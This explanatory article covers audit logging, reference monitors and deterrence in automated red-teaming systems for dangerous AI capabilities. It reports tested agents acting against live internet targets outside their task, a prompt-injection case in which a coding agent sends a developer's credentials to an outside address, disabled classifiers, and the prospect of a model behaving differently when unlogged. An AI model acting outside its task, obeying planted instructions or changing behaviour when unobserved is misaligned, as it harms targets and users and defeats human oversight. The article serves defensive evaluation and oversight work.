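# What audit logs can and cannot do in dual-use AI evaluation systems

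## Dual-use evaluation systems and the purpose of their logs

AI developers test whether their models can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. An evaluation system is the software, models, machines and people that run these tests and record the results. Much of the work can run without a person. A program can generate test inputs, the model under test responds, another model can score the responses, and the system can use the scores to choose what to try next. An audit log is a structured, time-ordered record of these events that someone can use later to check what happened and who or what caused it.

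Evaluation systems are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. An input that reveals a weakness to the developer also reveals it to anyone else who has the input. This risk is a large part of the reason to keep a log, but it also makes the log itself hazardous, since the log usually contains those inputs.

### Why developers test for dangerous abilities

Developers choose a model's safeguards based on test results. For example, according to its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic recently deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, because its assessments led it to treat the new model as having "CB-1" capabilities, a category in its own risk scheme. Outside organisations run such tests too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues,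 2026) describes external testing as an established part of risk assessment before release. One error it aims to reduce is the false negative, where a test misses a model's dangerous ability. This error now matters more because models are starting to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which sets out a minimal standard for safeguards from the research organisation FAR.AI.

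*FUSE* (2026), a framework for dual-use evaluations, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse. These evaluations therefore measure the potential for harm. Actual harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters screen the output.

This definition gives testers a reason to remove safeguards. If a model refuses a dangerous question, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. Charnock and colleagues therefore list, among the kinds of access an evaluator might need, a "helpful-only" model (a version without the training that teaches it to refuse) and the ability to turn off the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company evaluated several helpful-only snapshots during training. Measuring danger carefully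 can therefore require a model more dangerous than the one the public will get, and someone must have custody of that model during the test.

### One round of an automated test

Red teaming is the deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes an automated form in which one model writes candidate prompts, a second, the target model, responds to them, and a third, the judge, scores the responses. The judge can also be a person. The review adds that testers often prefer an older model for writing the prompts because its weaker safety training makes it more likely to produce them. The model that writes the prompts may therefore lack safeguards too.

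*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete round of a Microsoft Research system in seven steps. An example run has three risk categories, A, B and C (CART's default is twelve).

1. The system reads its memory of earlier rounds: how many tests each category has had, how many failures, and how serious they were.
2. A selection policy picks a category, say A, and a general strategy for testing it.
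3. If a stored test case fits, the system retrieves it as a starting point.
4. The prompt-writing model produces candidate prompt P, together with a description of what a safe response would look like.
5. The target model answers with response R. If the target is an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, it carries out a short task and leaves a trace of its actions.
6. The judge reads P and R and records whether the target failed, with ratings and reasons.
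7. The system computes a risk score, saves the full record and updates its memory for the next round.

The score in step 7 is a weighted sum. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments the judge rated severity, blast radius (how far the damage would spread) and reproducibility from 1 to 5, and its own confidence from 0 to 1, which the system multiplied by 5. The weights were 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. A failure with ratings of 4, 3 and 5 and a confidence of 0.8 would score

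$$0.35 \cdot 4 + 0.25 \cdot 3 + 0.20 \cdot 5 + 0.20 \cdot (5 \cdot 0.8) = 3.95$$

which falls just short of the top priority band, starting at 4.2. A response that the judge considers safe scores zero.

These results then shape the choice in step 2. For each category $r$, with $n_r$ tests and $f_r$ failures so far, CART draws a random number

$$\theta_r \sim \text{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

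and picks the category with the largest draw. Suppose A has had ten tests and six failures, B one test and no failure, and C ten tests and no failure. The draws for A will average 0.58, those for B 0.33 and those for C 0.08. Category A will usually win. B still gets its turn fairly often, since after a single test its draws scatter widely, while C will rarely come up. (CART applies this rule once an opening pass has covered every category.)

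Three events in each round need a record: the prompt, the evaluation and the selection decision, which is the choice of what to keep, change or drop for the next round. If the log keeps only prompts and scores, nobody can reconstruct why the system tested what it did. In CART the choice depends partly on chance, and an investigator can reproduce it from the run's history only if the operator fixed the random seed. Selection also affects every total in the log. Zhang and colleagues found that CART uncovered more failures than a replay of fixed prompts for every target model that had a baseline, but they warn that these figures do not estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The system concentrates its tests where it has already found failures, so a failure count from its log reflects the search as much as the model.

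The logged evaluation also includes more than a score, because judges make mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues cite work by Eiras and others in which modest changes to the style of a response changed a judge's rate of missed harms by up to 0.24 on the same data. CART keeps the full prompt and response, along with the judge's reasons and quoted evidence, so that a person or another model can score the case again instead of relying on a verdict that may be wrong.

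*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) applies the same loop to the design of whole testing systems. Its program tries several systems in each generation and keeps the best. It also carries forward two stores of prompts, one of failures and one of successes. In both AgenticRed and CART, the record is evidence for a later reviewer and also what the program uses to build its next attempt, so an operator who kept less of it would weaken the test as well as the log.

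### What the builders of these tools concede

People who build automated testing tools generally acknowledge that others could misuse them. Yuan and colleagues write that malicious actors could use their method to draw harmful content out of models, and that automation might make such attacks easier to build, though they judge the benefits to be substantially greater. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) calls methods of this kind dual use. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, raise the same concern. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark, warns that someone could use it to study where a model's safety boundaries lie, or to practise, but considers this unlikely.

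*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a study of an automated tool for testing the security of company networks, makes the most specific admission of dual-use risk. The tool packages expert methods into ready-made playbooks, which lowers the skill needed by authorized and unauthorized users alike. The paper responds that the techniques were already public, but concedes that an adversary could copy the software and delete its guardrails. It describes the guardrails as an aid to legitimate testers and does not claim that they would stop anyone else.

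Precautions vary widely. *AutoRed* (2025) releases its generated prompts only after reviewing each applicant's purpose. *CyberDualEval* relies on licence terms, documentation and warnings, which restrain only people who intend to comply. Yuan and colleagues plan to publish their code, best-performing systems and store of failed prompts.

These statements all describe what could happen, and none counts actual cases of misuse. They show that the builders recognise the danger, but they are little help in judging its size. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) comes closest to measuring it, classing 60 of 113 application-oriented systems (53.1%) as directly offensive or broadly dual-use. The survey classed systems by what they can do, so its count doesn't show how people have used them.

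### Locks, alarms and recordings

A preventive control, such as the lock on a pharmacy storeroom, stops an action before it takes effect. A detective control, such as a burglar alarm, identifies an action during or after it and raises an alert. A forensic control, such as a camera recording, preserves evidence from which people can reconstruct an event and assign responsibility. The police can use the recording to work out who broke in and what they took.

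The two main kinds of preventive control in an evaluation system are access limits and live checks. An access limit restricts who or what may use a model, tool, network, credential or record, and how much. A live check is a review that an action must pass before the system carries it out. CART has a simple access limit. It gives the agent under test imitation tools that record each call, return fixed answers and never touch a real file system, network or mailbox.

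An audit log can help stop misuse in progress only if it is read in time; after that, it can only help establish what happened. Similarly, a guard who watches a camera feed live can catch a thief in the act, but footage viewed the next morning can only help identify him. *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made this distinction for ordinary computer systems. Software can examine audit records as the system creates them, or a reviewer can go through them later in a batch. Some organisations keep the records as insurance and open them only after something has gone wrong. The bulletin cautions that manual review in real time is almost never feasible on large systems because of the volume of records, and this is still true.

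Detection delay is the time between an event and the moment when someone able to respond recognises it. Microsoft's *Site Security Planning* states that when this delay is long, the organisation ends up fixing the problem after the perpetrator has finished.

*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes an evaluation system that combines these controls. An AI agent tried to extract planted secrets from other models. As a preventive control, the interface replaced the secret with a placeholder in every reply it returned, so the agent learned whether it had succeeded without seeing the secret. The secret and a ledger of every request and response were stored in a folder with a written notice telling agents never to open it. The notice did not block access, so the researcher checked compliance afterwards by reading the transcripts of every session (a transcript is the record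 of one model run, with its inputs, outputs and tool calls). The researcher found no use of forbidden resources in any of the successful extractions. This review could not have prevented a violation, but the researcher could still have discarded the result.

A forensic record also has to show who was responsible for an action. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, written for computers that hold classified information, requires enough detail to trace an event to the individual or process that took the action, "or on whose behalf the actions were taken". The last clause matters more in AI evaluations than in the systems the guide was written for, because the action is often taken by a model, with the person responsible several steps removed.

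### Three risks

Things can go wrong in an evaluation system in three distinct ways, and a log helps to a different degree with each.

An authorised person may misuse the system. NIST gives the example of a personnel office employee who prints far more records than anyone else. Each printout is permitted, and only the pattern suggests that he is selling them. In AI testing, Charnock and colleagues imagine an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for his own cyberattack. A milder case has already occurred. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a credential and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

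The same article describes a larger failure, in the controls themselves. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had access. A single internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious traffic to a reviewer. The raw transcripts survived, and when Anthropic had a model search them, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the company conducted the review itself, up to eleven months after the conversations.

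A tested agent may act outside its task even when no person intends harm. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), commenting on Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, gives figures from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models in late July. In ten of those runs, the agent acted against real targets on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber classifiers the testers had disabled, took the other 2. The blog does not break the 122 runs down by model, so these figures do not give a rate for either model. They do show that the tested agent can itself be the source of danger, and can act so quickly that the detection delay is critical.

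Finally, stored outputs or logs may leak. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed transcripts can contain hazardous information, for instance about specific pathogens or weaknesses in a model's safeguards, which could do harm if exposed. Researchers who publish their data face the same problem. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) attaches release conditions to its raw pairs of attacks and responses because of their content. Reducing this risk can conflict with addressing the other two, because an investigator trying to establish what a person or an agent did wants the full text of every prompt and response, which is also what a thief would want. In 1997, NIST advised strictly controlling access to logs, even among security staff, since those who administer access rights may have no need to read them.

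## Why a record alone cannot stop an action

An evaluation system can record every step accurately and still have no way to stop any of them. Computer scientists worked out what stopping a step requires well before AI evaluations existed, first for shared military computers and then for software in general. Their results apply to AI agents with little change, because they hold for any running program, and an agent acts on the world through such a program.

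### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The main threat in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a user who already has legitimate access and writes programs to reach data above their clearance, so fences and guarded doors would not stop them.

Anderson's study recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device. The monitor compares each attempt with a list of what the program's user is allowed to do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. In an evaluation system, the target model's row might have "read" and "write" in the cell for a test folder and nothing in the cell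 for the internet. If the model tries to open an outside connection, the monitor checks the request against the table and blocks it.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, check every request, and be small enough to test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check during most of the operating system's work on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the mechanism did not solve the problem, because nobody could completely test its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers similarly failed the second requirement because the contractors' conversations bypassed them.

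Even a log that meets all three requirements cannot stop an action, because it cannot refuse a request. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson distinguishes the guard, which decides whether to grant each request, from auditing, which records the guard's decisions so that people can later work out what happened and why.

The monitor can also fail to catch misuse, because Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified every user and that other measures protect the equipment and communication lines. If a monitor had accepted the credential that a few of Anthropic's contractors misused, it would have granted their requests. In such a case, the log may hold the only sign of misuse.

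### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider expressed the idea mathematically in *Enforceable Security Policies*. His monitor follows a running program step by step and terminates it if the next step would break a rule. One example rule forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state when the program reads a file. It then allows every step except a send, and if the program attempts one, the monitor terminates it before the message leaves. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send messages, some of them obscure, and the rule's definition of "send" has to cover them all.

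Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can only enforce a rule that meets three conditions. Here, $\hat{P}(\sigma)$ means that a run $\sigma$ of the program complies with the rule.

- The rule must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can make up for it. If $\neg\hat{P}(\tau)$, then $\neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$ for every continuation $\sigma$.
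- Every violation must show after a finite number of steps. If $\neg\hat{P}(\sigma)$, then for some $i$ the first $i$ steps of $\sigma$ already break the rule.

Computer scientists call a rule like this a safety property. Access rules qualify, because the violation is the forbidden operation itself. A ban on leaking information does not, because it fails the first condition. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have output if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only the run that took place. Designers work around this by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also stops some harmless runs. An operator who wants to keep dangerous material inside an evaluation system can do the same. A monitor cannot enforce "this run reveals nothing about the material", but it can enforce the stricter rule "this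 run opens no outside connection".

Even a safety property is unenforceable if the monitor cannot halt the step that breaks it. Schneider gives the example of a deadline, since no monitor can stop time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds a theory around this point by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe. The monitor terminates the system before a controllable action can break the rule, but when an action it can only observe breaks the rule, it detects the violation without being able to prevent it.

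A passive log can record actions but cannot prevent them. Reading it faster does not change this, because even an alert sent one second after an action comes too late to stop it. But Basin and colleagues also show how observing one action can help control the next. One of their rules forbids any login for three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce the rule by refusing logins during that period. An operator could use an evaluation log in the same way, with a separate mechanism that cuts a run's network access as soon as the log shows an attempt to reach an address outside the test.

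These proofs assume that software can always decide whether an action breaks the rule. That is realistic for checking whether an address is on a list, but not for deciding whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, because the judges that score such answers make mistakes. A live check on content will therefore let some harmful outputs through and block some harmless ones.

### How much happens before someone responds

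When nothing stops harmful outputs as they occur, their number depends on how fast the system runs and how soon someone steps in. A simple estimate is

$$N = r \times p \times (d + s)$$

where $r$ is the number of actions per hour, $p$ the share of them that are harmful, $d$ the detection delay in hours and $s$ the time it then takes to respond. As an illustration, suppose a system runs 2,000 prompts an hour and 0.5% of them produce harmful outputs. A reviewer recognises the problem after 24 hours, and revoking access takes another 2. Then

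$$N = 2000 \times 0.005 \times (24 + 2) = 260$$

A live check that catches 90% of the harmful outputs before release would let the other 26 through. The table compares this with other changes to the same case.

| Change | Harmful outputs per hour | Hours until stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 26 | 260 |
| Access revoked immediately after detection | 10 | 24 | 240 |
| Problem recognised after 1 hour | 10 | 3 | 30 |
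| System limited to 200 prompts an hour | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| Live check that catches 90% | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| Live check, and problem recognised after 1 hour | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Recognising the problem within an hour works nearly as well as the live check, so reading logs quickly helps a lot against a steady stream of minor harms. It helps much less when a single output can cause serious harm, such as a working attack on a hospital network. The system in the example produces a harmful output every six minutes on average, so an hourly review will usually come too late to stop the first one.

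A live check can also shorten the detection delay if each block raises an alert. At nine blocked outputs an hour, the check in the example would give its first alert after about seven minutes on average. But if it also blocked 1% of the 1,990 harmless outputs, it would raise about 20 false alarms an hour alongside the nine real ones, and whoever was on call might start to ignore the alerts.

The formula is rough because it assumes a constant rate and treats all harmful outputs as equally bad, but it shows which delay to work on first. With the contractors' credential, nearly all the exposure came before Anthropic learned of the problem, so halving the response time would have made little difference.

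A response can also come too late to undo the harm. Lampson lists recovery, such as restoring a backup, among five defensive strategies, and notes that it helps a lot with damaged data and interrupted services but not with secrecy. An operator can restore a file that an agent has deleted. If the agent has sent the file to someone, revoking the agent's access and deleting the original will not remove the recipient's copy or any copies he has passed on. The log may show which file left and when, but not how many copies now exist, because the copying happens on computers that the log does not cover. In the example, revoking access prevents the 261st harmful output but does not undo the release of the first 260 if they have already left the system.

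### The case for checking afterwards

Strict prevention also has drawbacks. Lampson points out that banks can protect valuables against determined thieves with steel, time locks and multiple keys, but that people put very little in safe deposit boxes because they are expensive and inconvenient. In computing, people notice immediately when they have too little access because they cannot do their work, while too much access usually goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack. In *Usable Security* (2009), he adds that users get less useful work done if organisations force security on them. In *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* (2010), Peisert and Bishop likewise compare too little access to a denial of service for people trying to do their jobs.

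Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, proposed an "optimistic" alternative. In his example, an employee with an urgent deadline cannot print her proposal because someone has changed the printer's configuration. She cannot find the administrator, and she has no right to edit the configuration file because nobody foresaw that she would need it. Povey's system would let her edit the file and would record the change, and the administrator would decide later whether it was reasonable. If it was not, the administrator could reverse it and withdraw the privilege or punish her.

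This only works if users are generally trustworthy and rarely need such exceptions, and if the administrator can repair the damage. Povey therefore requires that every exceptional operation come with a second one that reverses its effects, and that an append-only log hold everything needed to reconstruct and undo it. He also keeps a category of dangerous actions that the system always blocks, and his prototype used a reference monitor to control access. His proposal thus combines a log with a monitor that allows more than strict prevention would. Povey thinks it may suit urgent, collaborative work such as health care, but not accounting, where the risk of fraud outweighs the benefit.

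*Information accountability* (Weitzner, Abelson and colleagues, 2008) makes a related argument about the use of information. Slides from MIT CSAIL give its principle that when someone has used information, it should be possible to determine what happened and pinpoint inappropriate use. The slides also revise an older definition of privacy, from control over what information others are told to control over what information they use. In one scenario, the US Centers for Disease Control investigates a case of drug-resistant tuberculosis while the patient is in a coma. Access rules written in advance could easily fail to cover such a case, and people could die while waiting for someone to amend them.

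These arguments apply to part of what an evaluation system does. Testers' needs are unpredictable, because they cannot list in advance the prompts that will expose a weakness, and a check that refused every dangerous-looking prompt would defeat the test. Whether the harm is reversible depends on where the output goes. While a harmful answer stays in an isolated system that few people can read, the operator can still delete it. Once it has left, or once an agent has stolen data from a real server, Povey's condition fails. This favours being lenient when generating and scoring prompts but strict about what leaves the system, much like Schneider's rule that lets a program read a file but then forbids it to send. Holding people accountable for how they use information is also limited to what happens inside the system, since someone who has learned how to make a weapon will use that knowledge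 where no evaluation log records it.

### Whom a log can deter

A log that nobody reads in time can still prevent misuse if people expect someone to read it later. According to Lampson, an attacker weighs the value of what he would gain against the risk of punishment, which is the cost of the punishment times the probability of receiving it. Deterrence works when

$$q \times C > G$$

where $G$ is the gain, $C$ the cost of the punishment and $q$ its probability. If misuse is worth $10,000 to someone and the punishment would cost him $100,000, any probability above 10% is enough. Lampson concludes that real-world security depends more on police than on locks, and that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers are more important than prevention. A long detection delay also does less damage here than in the exposure formula, because a sanction that arrives after a month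 may still deter, provided that the person is within reach.

A log can deter only an actor whom investigators can identify, who expects to be detected and who cares about the sanction. For Weitzner (2008), accountability means tying actions to consequences. A log cannot do this by itself, because someone has to read it, name the person responsible and impose the consequence.

Deterrence is best suited to employees and contractors because they are identifiable, have contracts and jobs to lose, and can learn about the log from their employer. Researchers have tested the idea on hospital staff with access to patients' records. But deterrence can easily fail even with staff. If five evaluators share an account, the log cannot show which of them sent a prompt, and if reviews never lead to anything, staff will learn that $q$ is close to zero. Dismissal and other sanctions an employer can impose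 are also unlikely to deter someone willing to give up a career to obtain a weapon.

Deterrence is a poor fit for an AI agent that acts outside its task. Investigators can use the log to identify the model and the run, but the run may be over by then, with no obvious target for a sanction. The developer can retrain or withdraw the model. That correction may prevent a repeat even if the agent never anticipated it, but deterrence requires a possible later penalty to influence what the agent does during the task. Lampson's argument concerns people who weigh gains against punishment, and it gives no reason to expect this of a model. A model that did respond to monitoring might also behave differently wherever it detected no log. Deterrence can still work on the people around the agent. An operator who could lose a job or a contract for leaving a test environment connected to the internet has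 a reason to check the network settings.

An audit log can deter an insider from leaking outputs and logs if the system also records who opens each transcript. It does little to deter an outsider who already has a copy. In slides with the same title as his essay, Lampson (2016) lists anonymous attacks from anywhere among the things that networks make possible. His essay also treats national security as a special case in which avoiding mistakes is more important, because the stakes are higher and no police or courts are available to punish attackers. A foreign intelligence service that steals transcripts about pathogens is such an attacker. The operator has to prevent the theft, because the prospect of being named in a log is unlikely to deter it.

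## What to record for each prompt, score and selection

Investigators can trace misuse and developers can correct wrong scores only if the log describes each event in enough detail. Ordinary computer logs mostly record who did what and when. An evaluation log also needs the content of prompts and responses, which the test measures, and links between events, because each round of a test builds on earlier ones.

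In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarise recent problem reports about his software. One report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. Nobody notices for days because the tool calls in the log all look normal. The log records both the file read and the outgoing request but doesn't link them, so the attack is hard to reconstruct.

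### Fields for each event

An evaluation log needs at least the fields below. Every record also needs its own identifier, the identifier of the run and the time.

| Event | What the record should hold |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Text, or a protected reference to it; parent prompts; version of the generator (the model or program that wrote it); settings; random seed; requesting identity |
| Evaluation | Prompt identifier; target version and settings; response; judge version; judge's instructions; score; any human override, with the reviewer's name and reasons |
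| Selection decision | Candidates compared; scores used; rule; threshold; result; rejected candidates |

The log should record the full prompt that the target model received. Evaluation software often adds instructions, tool descriptions and earlier messages to what a tester typed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these pieces come from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, which can make it hard to reconstruct what an agent received. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, stores both the user's original request and the prompt that reached the model. An outside tester cannot log a provider's hidden instructions but can mark them as unknown in the record.

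If the text is dangerous, the log can hold a reference to a copy in a restricted store. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) suggests logging hashes and redacted summaries that point to fuller logs under stricter access controls. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Anyone who has the text can recompute the hash and check that it matches, but the hash does not contain the text. With hashes alone, a reviewer could confirm that a leaked prompt came from the system but could not rescore a response. The restricted copy therefore has to be kept for as long as anyone might need to rescore the response.

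The generator's version can greatly change the result. In *SoK*, a comparison of methods for testing prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran one method with four different models helping to write the prompts. Against the same target, the share of attempts that produced harmful output ranged from 27% to 61%, and they conclude that testers should log which models helped. The settings matter for the same reason. They include the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and which of the target's safeguards were on.

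The record of who made a request should name a person as well as any program acting for that person. When one agent passes work to another, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent logs, records which agent made the request, the matching event in that agent's own log and how much authority that agent passed on. A reviewer can trace these entries back to a person if the earliest entry names one.

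An evaluation record needs the grader's version and instructions because scoring faults are common. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging what the grader received, the rubric it applied and its decision. In two of their examples, a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance, and overly strict answer ranges in CORE-Bench, another benchmark, led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

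They also found faults themselves in τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test. They first searched the logs for tasks that almost no agent solved and that stronger agents failed relatively often. They then gave model judges the full prompt, the agent's log, its answer and the official answer, but withheld the original grade, and checked the judges' findings by hand. Half of the 50 tasks had errors, such as ambiguous instructions or an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. A list of passes and failures might have raised suspicion about some tasks, but diagnosing them required more detailed records.

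Judges can also disagree when none of them has a bug. Hong and colleagues scored one safeguard with three judges. Harmful output rose by 3.2 percentage points under their main judge, fell by 0.8 points under a second judge (statistically indistinguishable from zero), and fell by 2.0 points under a simple check for refusals. A reader who doesn't know which judge produced the score can't tell whether the safeguard helped. When the researchers rescored identical outputs, the results also depended on how they had described the forbidden behaviour to the judge.

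When a person overrules the judge, the log should keep both scores. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a commercial testing platform on which reviewers can reclassify a result and record their reasons. For example, a judge may count a response as a complete failure when the model complied only in part and added warnings. The platform then recomputes all totals, which improves them, but a later investigator also needs the original score because the system may already have used it to choose the next prompt.

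The log of a sleep-support system is a good model for recording selection decisions. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews a person's smartphone reminders and decides which to add, change, keep or remove. The log lists every reminder reviewed, the decision on each, the reason and any errors, so reminders that the agent dropped still appear. One author tried the system on their own data, which is enough to show that such a log is feasible. Users can edit the file that specifies what the agent records. In an evaluation system, this would let a tester shorten the log, so the operator should restrict and record such edits.

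The meaning of a percentage also depends on whether it counts rejected and invalid cases. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, one helper model refused to write 12 of 100 prompts. The method succeeded 44 times, which is 44% of all attempts but 50% of the 88 that went ahead. Both figures are correct, but a reader can convert one into the other only if the log includes the refusals. Hong and colleagues also report excluding 4.3% of the judgments in one benchmark as invalid.

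### A worked example

Suppose a museum has a chat assistant that should answer in no more than 50 words. A tester, Maria Ortiz, starts run 41 to find questions that make it exceed this limit. The generator writes candidate question P1, then P2 and P3 as variations of P1, and P4 as a variation of P3. The judge, version 1.2 of a small program, counts the words in each response. The last column shows the word counts that a corrected version of the judge produced later.

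| Candidate | Parent | Question | Words, judge 1.2 | Words, judge 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | None | What can I see in an hour? | 38 | 38 |
| P2 | P1 | What can I see in an hour with two children? | 64 | 64 |
| P3 | P1 | Plan an hour for me, room by room. | 31 | 92 |
| P4 | P3 | Plan an hour for me, floor by floor. | 45 | 58 |

The system keeps the candidate with the longest answer over the limit and develops it further. Its selection record might look like this:

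```
event:        selection 1, run 41
requested by: m.ortiz
candidates:   P1, P2, P3, P4
scores used:  38, 64, 31, 45 (judge 1.2)
rule:         keep the longest answer over the threshold
threshold:    50 words
result:       keep P2
rejected:     P1, P3, P4
```

A week later, a colleague notices that judge 1.2 stops counting at the first blank line. She searches the log for every evaluation by that version and runs version 1.3 on the stored responses. The answers to P3 and P4 had several paragraphs, so the old judge had missed most of P3's answer and part of P4's. Three of the four candidates broke the limit, rather than one, and the system should have kept P3.

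She adds the corrected scores as new records and leaves the old ones in place. If she overwrote them, the log would show the system choosing P2 over a candidate with a much higher score, and nobody could tell why.

The parent links also let her find every later candidate that descends from P2. The responses to those candidates are genuine, and she can rescore them. But she cannot find out from the log what the system would have discovered by developing P3, because the system never wrote any prompts descended from P3. To learn that, she has to restart the search from the selection decision.

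The log also shows that the account m.ortiz started the run and that the system did not delete the failures it rejected. If someone had deleted the record of P3, both P4 and the selection record would still refer to it. The links would not help with a candidate that nobody ever recorded. (Cryptographic protection, which can reveal changes to existing records, would not help with this either.)

The log shows that Ortiz's account requested the prompts, but not why she wanted the answers. Her reason is unimportant for a museum guide. In a test of dangerous chemistry, however, a tester doing the job and a tester collecting material for personal use could leave identical records if both stayed within the assigned task. Investigators would need other evidence, such as messages or interviews, to tell them apart. The log also cannot show what happened to a response after someone copied it out of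 the system, for instance by photographing the screen.

Ojewale and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a bank whose chat assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. A good audit trail lets the bank establish which version was running, what settings it used and who had approved it. The bank still has to interview staff to find out why the customer received that advice, because the trail gives the order of events but, in the paper's words, "not causal explanation".

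### Published schemas compared

A schema is a fixed list of fields that every record follows. The table compares four recent schemas. The column for Chen and colleagues describes a single sample entry, which they offer as an illustration rather than a ready-to-use design.

| Field | Ojewale and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | *Agent Flight Recorder* | *AgentAudit* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Actor | User and session | Requesting agent, when agents pass on work | Not listed |
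| Model and software | Identifiers for model, dataset and deployment | Model and platform versions | Hashes of the agent's program, tools and skills | Model under test |
| Input | In the prototype, a hash and optional preview of each request | Tool arguments; hash of the user's intent | Proposed tool and arguments; sources the agent read | Original request; prompt as received; tool arguments |
| Output | In the prototype, a hash and optional preview of each response | Status, size and hash of the output; side effects | Observable outcome | Tool responses; changes to the environment; final response |
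| Links | Shared identifiers; hash of the previous event | Session, plan step and tool call | Parent event in the requesting agent's log | Sequence of steps in one task |
| Permission | Approvals, waivers and attestations | Policy, its version and its decision | Guardrail verdicts, policy version and human approval | Not listed |
| Written reasoning | No core field | Short description of the plan step | Left out on purpose | Included when available |

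The schemas differ because they serve different purposes. Ojewale and colleagues' schema covers a model's whole life, from its training data to its use by customers, and records human decisions as separate events. If a manager waives a safety check, the entry includes the manager's name, the reason and the conditions. An evaluation team could use the same kind of entry to record permission to run a test without safeguards. But the prototype keeps little of the text itself, so a reviewer would need the fuller underlying logs to rescore responses.

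*AgentAudit* is better suited to rescoring. Its scoring modules use only the stored trace, so a team can apply a fixed or new module to old runs without rerunning the agent. It would be less useful for finding out who started or allowed a run.

All four schemas follow a model or agent through a task or deployment, rather than a search that compares candidates, so an evaluation team would have to add the selection record. The design by Ojewale and colleagues makes this fairly easy, because each record has a free-form "details" field and organisations can write profiles that make extra fields compulsory. Their example is a profile for high-risk systems that requires approval before any deployment. A profile for evaluations could similarly reject a selection record that does not list the losing candidates.

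Logs from prompt-testing tools are closer to the prompt and evaluation records an evaluation system needs. The platform that Dheekonda and colleagues describe logs every prompt, response and score, along with any change the software made to the prompt, and links each finding to the full conversation. Hong and colleagues publish records with sample identifiers, outputs, settings, query counts and judge configurations. They warn that the query count may include calls to helper models or judges, so it does not always equal the number of prompts that reached the target. Logs therefore need written definitions even for simple fields such as counts.

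Teams will also need fields they did not foresee. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a schema for recording why an agent made each decision. The schema adds fields over time but never removes old ones, so a search written for last year's records should still work on this year's.

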